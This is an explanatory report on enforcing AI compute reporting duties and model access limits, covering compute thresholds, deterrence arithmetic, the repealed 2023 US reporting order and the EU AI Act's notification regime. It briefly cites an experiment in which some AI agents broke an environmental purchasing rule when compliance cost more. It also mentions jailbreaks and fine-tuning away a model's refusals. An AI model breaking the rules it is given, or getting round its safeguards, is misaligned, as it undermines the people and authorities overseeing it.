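# Enforcing AI compute reporting and limits on model access

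## What makes a reporting duty or an access limit enforceable

Governments that want to keep track of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models use two kinds of rule. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a training run, a finished model, a computing cluster or an incident. For example, a company that plans an unusually large training run may have to notify a government office before starting. An access restriction limits who may use a model or hold a copy of it. If a model is very good at finding security holes in software, a government might let its developer sell it to banks and power companies but not offer it to the general public.

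Reporting duties and access limits are both new. The first reporting duty tied to computing power dates from October 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

### Weights, and two ways to use a model

The core of a model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or, a little loosely, weights. Training runs huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts those numbers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model.

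Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). This leaves the developer in control, since it can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the copies.

API access is less secure than it looks. A customer can collect a model's answers and train a second model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, can copy some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Even an authorized customer can also write a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should refuse.

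### Counting compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, though engineers also use the word for the hardware. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's FLOP per second would correspond to the car's speed.

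A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is banned, from regulated thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Four of the proposals specify a strict threshold for total training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

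The usual estimate of training compute is short:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the six. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The program must then work backwards to determine how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The estimate leaves out the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total for the models in that paper. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) arrived at the same factor.

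Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 is almost exactly this size, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens according to the tables in *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023).

The formula can mislead an outsider who doesn't know how many of a model's parameters are active. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, a design called mixture of experts, and for these N has to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. For training on 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who knew only the total parameter count would calculate 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much.

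A checker can also estimate the same total from the hardware. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the European Union's AI Act, describes both methods, one starting from the model's parameters and the other from the chips. Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. If the formula's total is right, each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a rate the checker can compare with the chip's specification.

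No standard defines which training work counts toward a compute threshold. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends counting only pre-training, the long first stage on general data, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and each round would otherwise need a new calculation. European law counts more than pre-training. Heim thinks precision matters little, since each generation of models uses roughly ten times the compute of the last. That seems right for a model far above a threshold, but for one close to it, the definition may determine whether the developer has to report at all.

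### Why regulators chose compute

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. A regulator would presumably prefer to measure danger directly, but tests of what a model can do come after training, when the money is spent and the weights can already be stolen, and two competent evaluators can reach different results. Compute also tracks cost. As Heim points out, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about ten times as much as a run of 10^25, so a high threshold covers rich companies and exempts university laboratories. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can confirm heavy use without seeing how the model works.

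The other attraction of compute is that it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public. Two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. Very few companies also control the supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

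Critics answer that training compute is easy to measure but may be the wrong thing to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects their arguments and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, research has found that this improvement is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 about two and a half years later. Distillation and the reuse of existing models reduce the compute needed further. A developer can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it compute for longer on each one, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared attaches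 any duty to that kind of compute.

Heim replies that a threshold should only be a first trigger, an easy way for an authority to identify which models deserve a closer look. At any given moment, a developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. This is a fair defence of thresholds that are kept up to date, but it does little to support one that stays fixed for years.

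Tracking compute helps much less with enforcing access limits than with enforcing reporting duties. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips that somebody had to buy, power and cool. But Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to find the machine it is running on. Access limits therefore depend mainly on who holds the weights and what the provider knows about its customers.

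### Five conditions for enforcement

A duty with a clear trigger can still go unenforced. The rule must also cover the right actors, and someone must be able to detect a breach and attribute it to a particular firm or person. An authority must be able to impose a sanction in time for it to matter, and its power to do so must survive a legal challenge. If any of these conditions fails, a determined violator can escape enforcement.

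A compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP at the time of writing, up from two in 2017, so a low threshold overwhelms the regulator with reports. A high threshold misses specialised models in biology or chemistry, which may be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute. A developer can also avoid the rule by renting a data centre in a country without one.

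Violations are hardest to detect when the only evidence is the firm's own report. A regulator cannot easily tell a developer that illegally files nothing from one that has nothing to file. Satellite images will show most large data centres, but Sastry and colleagues caution that they do not show which models the chips inside are training, or whether the work involves AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

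Attribution is a separate problem. If stolen weights appear on a public website, someone has clearly broken an access limit, but it may be impossible to prove who. A developer might also split a training run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a part that looks innocent. Heim considers this impractical at the frontier because, if the next generation needs ten times the compute of a threshold set just above today's models, the developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and keep the arrangement secret from all of them. The argument is convincing for a run far above the threshold, but less so for a run at twice the threshold, which would need only a few providers.

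Enforceability also depends on the sanction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no system of governance prevents every failure, which makes it difficult for regulators to justify harsh penalties for an isolated one. A firm that followed the regulator's published guidance can often expect no more than an instruction to fix the problem, so in practice the duty amounts to something like due diligence. Timing matters most with open weights, because a fine imposed three years after publication may warn other firms but does not remove the copies already in circulation. With API access, the provider can shut off service the same day.

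Enforcement depends on legal authority, a condition engineers tend to forget. A court may rule that an agency exceeded its statute, or a new government may withdraw its predecessor's order, as happened with the 2023 US reporting order. Compliance can weaken well before a court rules, because a firm that expects to win has less reason to comply.

### When breaking the rule pays

The standard model of deterrence compares what a firm gains from a breach with what it can expect to lose. A breach stops paying when

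p × S > G

where p is the probability of detection, S the sanction and G the gain. Suppose that a developer would make $200 million by skipping a report and launching its model early, and that the authority has a 25% chance of finding out. (These numbers are invented.) The sanction must then exceed $200 million ÷ 0.25, which is $800 million. A fine of $500 million sounds severe, yet its expected cost is only $125 million, and on average the developer ends up $75 million ahead by keeping quiet. If the authority could raise its chance of detection to 50%, any sanction above $400 million would do. At 5% it would need more than $4 billion, which few legislatures would write into a statute and few start-ups could pay.

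The detection rate has to count only violations that end in a penalty. If half of the discovered cases fail because nobody can prove responsibility or a court overturns the order, the rate falls from 25% to 12.5% and the necessary sanction doubles to $1.6 billion.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Indian data protection. In its example, compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year. A firm that doesn't comply faces a 15% chance of a 2.5 billion rupee fine and a further 1 billion in lost reputation. Its expected loss is 525 million, about five times the cost of complying, and complying stays cheaper as long as the chance of being penalized is above about 3%. The paper concludes that regulators should worry more about their capacity to detect breaches than about the size of the fine. But that conclusion depends on the fine being much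 larger than the cost of compliance. A frontier AI developer may gain months of lead over its competitors from a breach, and it's far from obvious that a statutory maximum fine would exceed the value of that lead.

The inequality also leaves out delay. For a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, an $800 million fine five years away is equivalent to about $500 million today, so the fine in the invented case would have to be nearly $1.3 billion. Reputational damage reduces the fine needed. If exposure alone would cost the developer $300 million in lost customers, the fine has to cover only the remaining $500 million of the $800 million.

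Real firms may not make this calculation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the problem, assumes that providers maximise expected profit, but acknowledges that real ones may be risk-averse, reason imperfectly or coordinate with each other. People also obey rules when nobody is watching if they think the rules are fair and accept the authority that sets them, and research on older reporting regimes has measured this. A penalty might weaken that motive. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) warns that naming a sanction can turn an obligation into a cost-benefit calculation that favours violation. The warning is based on an experiment that gave twelve AI agents an environmental rule for large purchases and a list of suppliers on which the certified ones cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage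 points between models. This is weak evidence about companies, because their managers, unlike language models, answer to shareholders and can go to prison.

### Binding rules, promises, and promises under threat

Unlike the rules discussed so far, much of AI governance has no law or penalty behind it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in most places a company can abandon its framework without breaking a statute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a public commitment to security testing could still create a duty of care towards people whom a model later harms, and that a company that falsely claims to follow its own policy could face a claim for false advertising. Both claims need a plaintiff, and usually some harm that has already happened.

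A company may make a formally voluntary commitment because refusing would bring something worse, such as a formal order, a lost government contract or a stricter law. Such a commitment falls between a binding rule and a free promise. The deterrence condition still applies, with S as the loss to the company from the threatened step and p as the chance that the government takes it, though p now depends more on politics than on inspectors. Officials can reach such an arrangement in days, without waiting for a legislature. But because the company consents, there is no order for a court to review, so the company's compliance is poor evidence that the government could have compelled it.

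## The United States compute reporting order of 2023 and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and secure development of AI, on October 30, 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It lets the president use powers that Congress has already granted, but not create new ones. Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters.

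### Who had to report, and what

The developer's duty applied to companies that were building, or showed an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was, or could easily become, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

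That definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. By the 6 × N × D formula, a biological model with 10 billion parameters would reach the lower threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens. This threshold fits the definition badly, since a model that handles only protein sequences is arguably neither broadly trained nor useful across many contexts. The order applied the threshold to "any model" above it, which suggests that such a model had to be reported, but a company could have argued otherwise.

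A developer had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected both the training and the weights from intruders. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require a licence, so a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model.

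Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, but not what customers did with it. The duty also covered firms that only rented out chips. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Section 4.2 also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, under a different statute.

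The reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, equals roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip of the time, at about 10^15 operations per second each. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At a third of that speed, which is about what the Llama 3.1 figures imply, it would need five weeks. A cluster half the size could do the same job in ten weeks, and its owner would not have had to report it. The cluster reports therefore could not have given the government a full list of places where a reportable training run might happen.

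### The Defense Production Act

The order imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 4.2 of the order relied on section 705 of the Act, which concerns information, and not on the emergency powers over production for which the Act is best known. Those powers let a president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate scarce materials. In March 2020, for example, President Donald Trump delegated powers under the Act to the health secretary to deal with hoarding of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

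Section 705 gives the president very broad powers to demand reports, require firms to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that these powers cover studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. But an authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

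Anyone who wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000, and it is far below the $800 million needed to deter the developer in the earlier invented example. The threat of prison must matter more to an executive, though a prosecutor would have to prove that the failure was wilful. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order is in contempt. Court orders work well against a known company that refuses to answer, but much less well against one that answers falsely or that the government has never heard of.

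The order used the Defense Production Act, a law about military supply, to collect safety tests on chatbots. The objection is that Congress gave presidents a power to study industrial capacity, and the order turned it into continuing oversight of a civilian technology. The administration's description of the policy lends this some support. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. That purpose is consumer safety, which the Act's definition of national defence does not mention, though the definition is wide enough to include homeland security and critical infrastructure abroad.

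Commerce gave a different justification in its proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know how many American firms can supply advanced models and whether it should encourage more. Commerce wanted safety test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident. It wanted security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. It also argued that defence planners have to prepare for adversaries who use such models, for instance to develop weapons.

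This answer is good for the count of firms and clusters and for the protection of weights. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself, since the model may never have any connection to weapons. Still, the 2003 amendment gives Commerce broad discretion, and what an enemy could do with a stolen model is a defence question. Nobody seems to have tested this legal authority in court before the repeal.

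### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. On January 29, Boak reported that the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two firms could both report testing for cyberattack skills but have run quite different tests.

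Some companies replied. The proposed rule refers to "companies that completed the survey" and excuses those that had submitted complete information from submitting it again. It does not name the companies or give the number of replies or refusals. This is largely because the Act forbids officials to publish information that a company has submitted in confidence, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully discloses such information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to report.

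The survey shows that an agency can get a reporting scheme running in three months under an existing law. But this was an easy case. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. Llama 3.1 had used little more than a third of the compute that would have required a report. Most of what companies could report in January 2024 must therefore have been plans.

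BIS also had to identify the companies to survey. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), a client note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that the existing survey regulations required nothing of a company until BIS issued it a survey. A developer that BIS had overlooked could therefore legally stay silent.

### The rule that Commerce proposed

The September 2024 proposal would have closed that gap by making the duty automatic. The text in the Federal Register (2024) would have required any American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, and anyone else located in the United States, to notify BIS by email of a training run above 10^26 operations or a new cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The duty would have applied to universities as well as companies. Notices would have been due four times a year and had to include plans for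 the following six months, so a notice on April 15 would have covered everything planned until October 15.

BIS would then send detailed questions on the topics listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. After a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. This requirement is sensible because a known developer that filed nothing would be in breach, and a clerk could spot that. It would not have exposed a developer that had never filed.

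The timetable was slow, given that a large training run can finish within a few months. If a company decided on April 16 to start a run and began on May 1, its notice was not due until July 15, and its answers to the detailed questions might not arrive until mid-August, when a 100-day run would already be over. But a developer has to secure chips for a run of this size well in advance, so the six-month forecast would probably include most such runs.

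The order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with links above 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed raising the threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the single-datacenter requirement, which excluded clusters with slower links but could include faster ones spread over several buildings. The proposal also defined training to include pre-training and fine-tuning, and left biological models to a separate survey.

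Another change specified that the cluster's speed should be counted "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers advertise twice the speed for chips doing this. *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, mistakenly gives the threshold as "with sparsity", which would bring in clusters with half as many chips. A company filling in the form could make the same mistake. The proposal also didn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, although many AI chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A cluster of 60,000 H100s falls below the threshold if its speed is counted in 16-bit operations and above it if counted in 8-bit operations.

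Cost was probably the smallest problem with the reporting requirement. BIS expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. With 15 respondents, that is about 330 hours each, or two working weeks per quarter for one employee. Freshfields agreed that established AI companies would face no significant cost, and noted that similar reporting duties for defence suppliers had not hurt profits or driven firms to relocate. It was more concerned that the government could use the answers as a basis for export controls on the companies that supplied them, a prospect that gives companies a reason to disclose as little as they can.

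BIS also called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. A single office would have held the training plans, security arrangements and known weaknesses of every leading American developer, making it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

Some of the pressure over scope was for a wider rule. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-team tests, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. The employee channel and the registry would have given BIS evidence from outside the reporting company's management, which the proposal did not provide. The proposal let BIS send back an incomplete answer but set out no procedure for checking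 whether a complete one was true. Section 705 would have allowed inspections and sworn testimony, but there is no public sign that BIS used either on an AI developer, so nobody outside the government can say how accurate the reports were.

### The repeal

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. That day, he revoked Order 14110 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), along with 77 other orders and memoranda of the previous administration. The text gives no reason specific to AI for revoking Order 14110.

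Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, but some accounts, including the OECD's database of national AI policies (2026), credit Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable, since the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) opens by stating that it revokes certain AI policies. However, it later refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which indicates that the order had already been revoked. Trump's March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms that Order 14148 revoked it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also identifies Order 14148.

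Order 14179 separately directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. It does not mention the reporting rule by name, and the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) treated the consequences as unsettled. They were simpler for the proposed rule, because a proposal binds nobody and this one cited the revoked order as part of its authority. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the rule as never finalised, though it relies on a copy from November 2024. Whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal makes little practical difference.

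Neither of Trump's orders mentions the reports that companies had already filed. The Act's confidentiality clause did not depend on Biden's order, so it presumably still protects them. The clause also makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether Commerce kept, used or discarded the reports.

If Commerce had finished the rule in time, the new administration would probably have needed a second rulemaking to remove it, with a published proposal and another round of comments. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. But the duty to report rested on an executive order, and it ended when the new president revoked that order, less than a year after the first survey. A developer that disliked the survey in the autumn of 2024 could wait for the election instead of challenging it in court.

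The power in section 705 remains after the order's repeal. It lasts as long as the Act is in force and for two years afterwards, so a president could bring back the reports by sending out a new survey, without asking Congress. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI, number 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

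## The European Union's duty to notify large models

The European Union put its reporting duty in a statute, the AI Act, so no single leader can revoke it. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for large models cover any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce those rules, and it does so through its AI Office.

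The Act sorts large models into two tiers. The lower tier contains general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally in this tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Providers, the Act's word for companies that put a model on the market, must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

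The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

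### The presumption and the two-week deadline

A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so *Article 51* presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. That is a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. Llama 3.1 was trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two thresholds.

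The provider then has to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows at most two weeks from the day the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider usually learns this in advance, because it reserves its chips long before it uses them. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If a company decides on a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on March 1, its notice is due by March 15, even if training starts in May. Under the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed, a company could have waited three months to report a plan made just after a quarterly deadline. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, since later training adds to it.

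The notice is short. The provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. It does not need the Commission's permission to go ahead with the training.

Only a company that places a model on the EU market is a provider. A developer that trains a very large model and uses it only for its own research may therefore never have to notify the European Commission, although the Commission does count internal use as placing the model on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells. A developer can also state clearly that its model is not for the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider, and it may know little about how the model was made.

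### Contesting the classification, and imposing it

A provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards do not help its case, because in the European Commission's view a dangerous model with good safeguards still belongs in the systemic-risk tier, where the Act requires such safeguards.

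Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties. They apply from the moment the model qualifies and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If the facts later change substantially, the acceptance lapses and the provider must notify the Commission again.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as upper-tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

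The Commission can likewise designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then apply from the day the model qualified, so the provider legally gains no time by staying silent, and it risks a fine for the missing notice. But the Commission first has to learn that the model exists and is large enough. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of upper-tier models, subject to trade secrecy. This list would help the Commission find unreported models, because an employee or a competitor could see that one was missing.

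### Which compute counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, whereas Heim recommended counting only pre-training. The Commission's measure includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is model-generated training material. If a developer builds on the weights of an older model, the compute used to train that model counts as well.

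Synthetic data can account for most of the total compute. Suppose a developer uses a model of the same size to generate ten samples for every one it keeps. The Commission wants all ten counted. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to produce, plus the usual six to train on. The total of 26 is more than four times what the 6 × N × D formula gives.

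However, the developer may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission's reason is that such data may look like other public text. This is sensible for a developer that downloads the data, but one that generated the data could also use the exemption to stay under the threshold, if it is willing to share the data with competitors.

The count also excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score answers. In distillation, the provider can ignore the compute used to train the parent model. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that it never sells, distil it into a small one, and count only the compute used to train the small model and to produce any unpublished data the parent generated for it.

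Providers may estimate the total from the model's design, using the 6 × N × D formula where it fits, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed that the training achieves. Ten thousand H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, would reach the threshold in about 29 days:

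10^4 × (2.53 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Every operation counts the same whatever its precision, a point the American proposal left open for clusters. The provider's estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and so files nothing, may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and the Commission would find it hard to call that provider negligent.

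### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of the new version if its own training used more than a third of the original's compute. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an upper-tier model. If the original was in the upper tier, the European Commission presumes that the new version is too, and the company must notify the Commission.

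The original developer gets no such allowance. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training as work on the same model, so the compute used in each round of fine-tuning counts toward that model's total.

The Commission concedes that few modifications now use a third of the original model's training compute. It chose that threshold because it believes a change on that scale produces risks that the original developer could not have foreseen. But a company can train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and it would normally still count as a user of someone else's model.

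### The powers in force since August 2026

Providers had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers in steps. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with outside experts if it chooses, and demand access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the provider restrict the model's availability,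 withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may negotiate first, and it can make a provider's promises legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

Evaluating a model is a good way to expose a false claim about what it can do, but it is much less useful for exposing a false compute figure, because testing a finished model does not reveal how many operations went into training it. To check that figure, the Commission would need training records, invoices or some technical check on the chips. A recall works only while the provider still controls the weights.

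Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. An incomplete answer carries the same maximum as any other breach. Christoph and the law firm Steptoe both mention a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or giving false answers, but the official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, has no such tier for these providers. The Commission can fine a provider for negligence, whereas an American prosecutor would have had to prove that a company wilfully failed to report. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

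The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, added inspections and recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. These seem to apply to AI systems, the products that companies build on models, rather than to the models themselves.

### Would the fine deter?

Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Suppose Alphabet could gain €200 million by hiding a training run, the same gain as in the earlier invented example but in euros. By the condition p × S > G, the maximum fine would deter it if the chance of being caught and punished were above about 2.2%, since 0.022 × €9 billion is roughly €200 million.

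A developer with a turnover of €5 billion and the same opportunity would face a maximum fine of €150 million. That is less than the gain, so the breach would be profitable even if detection were certain. At the 25% chance of punishment in the earlier example, the necessary fine was €800 million, and the cap only reaches that level for a company with a turnover of about €26.7 billion. The €15 million minimum raises the cap only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A cap based on turnover therefore deters large, established technology companies better than young developers with small sales.

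Losing the EU market would hurt such a developer more than a fine would. If it made a fifth of its sales there, a year's withdrawal would cost it €1 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. But the Commission has to act proportionately, so it could hardly justify a withdrawal, or even the maximum fine, for a late notice about a model that turned out to be harmless. The threat is more credible when the provider has hidden something dangerous.

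### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission has not said how many notifications it has received. In an FAQ on its new powers, it says that the AI Office has obtained information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases in which they are not enough.

Much of the information comes through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Steptoe's summary of the safety chapter, a company that signs gives the AI Office its framework for managing risk and submits a report on each upper-tier model before release. For companies that sign, the Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the Code, and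 it may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way and can expect more questions.

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds Microsoft. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign, but this does not exempt it from the Act. The Code is a promise made under threat, like those described earlier, except that the threat is a law already in force.

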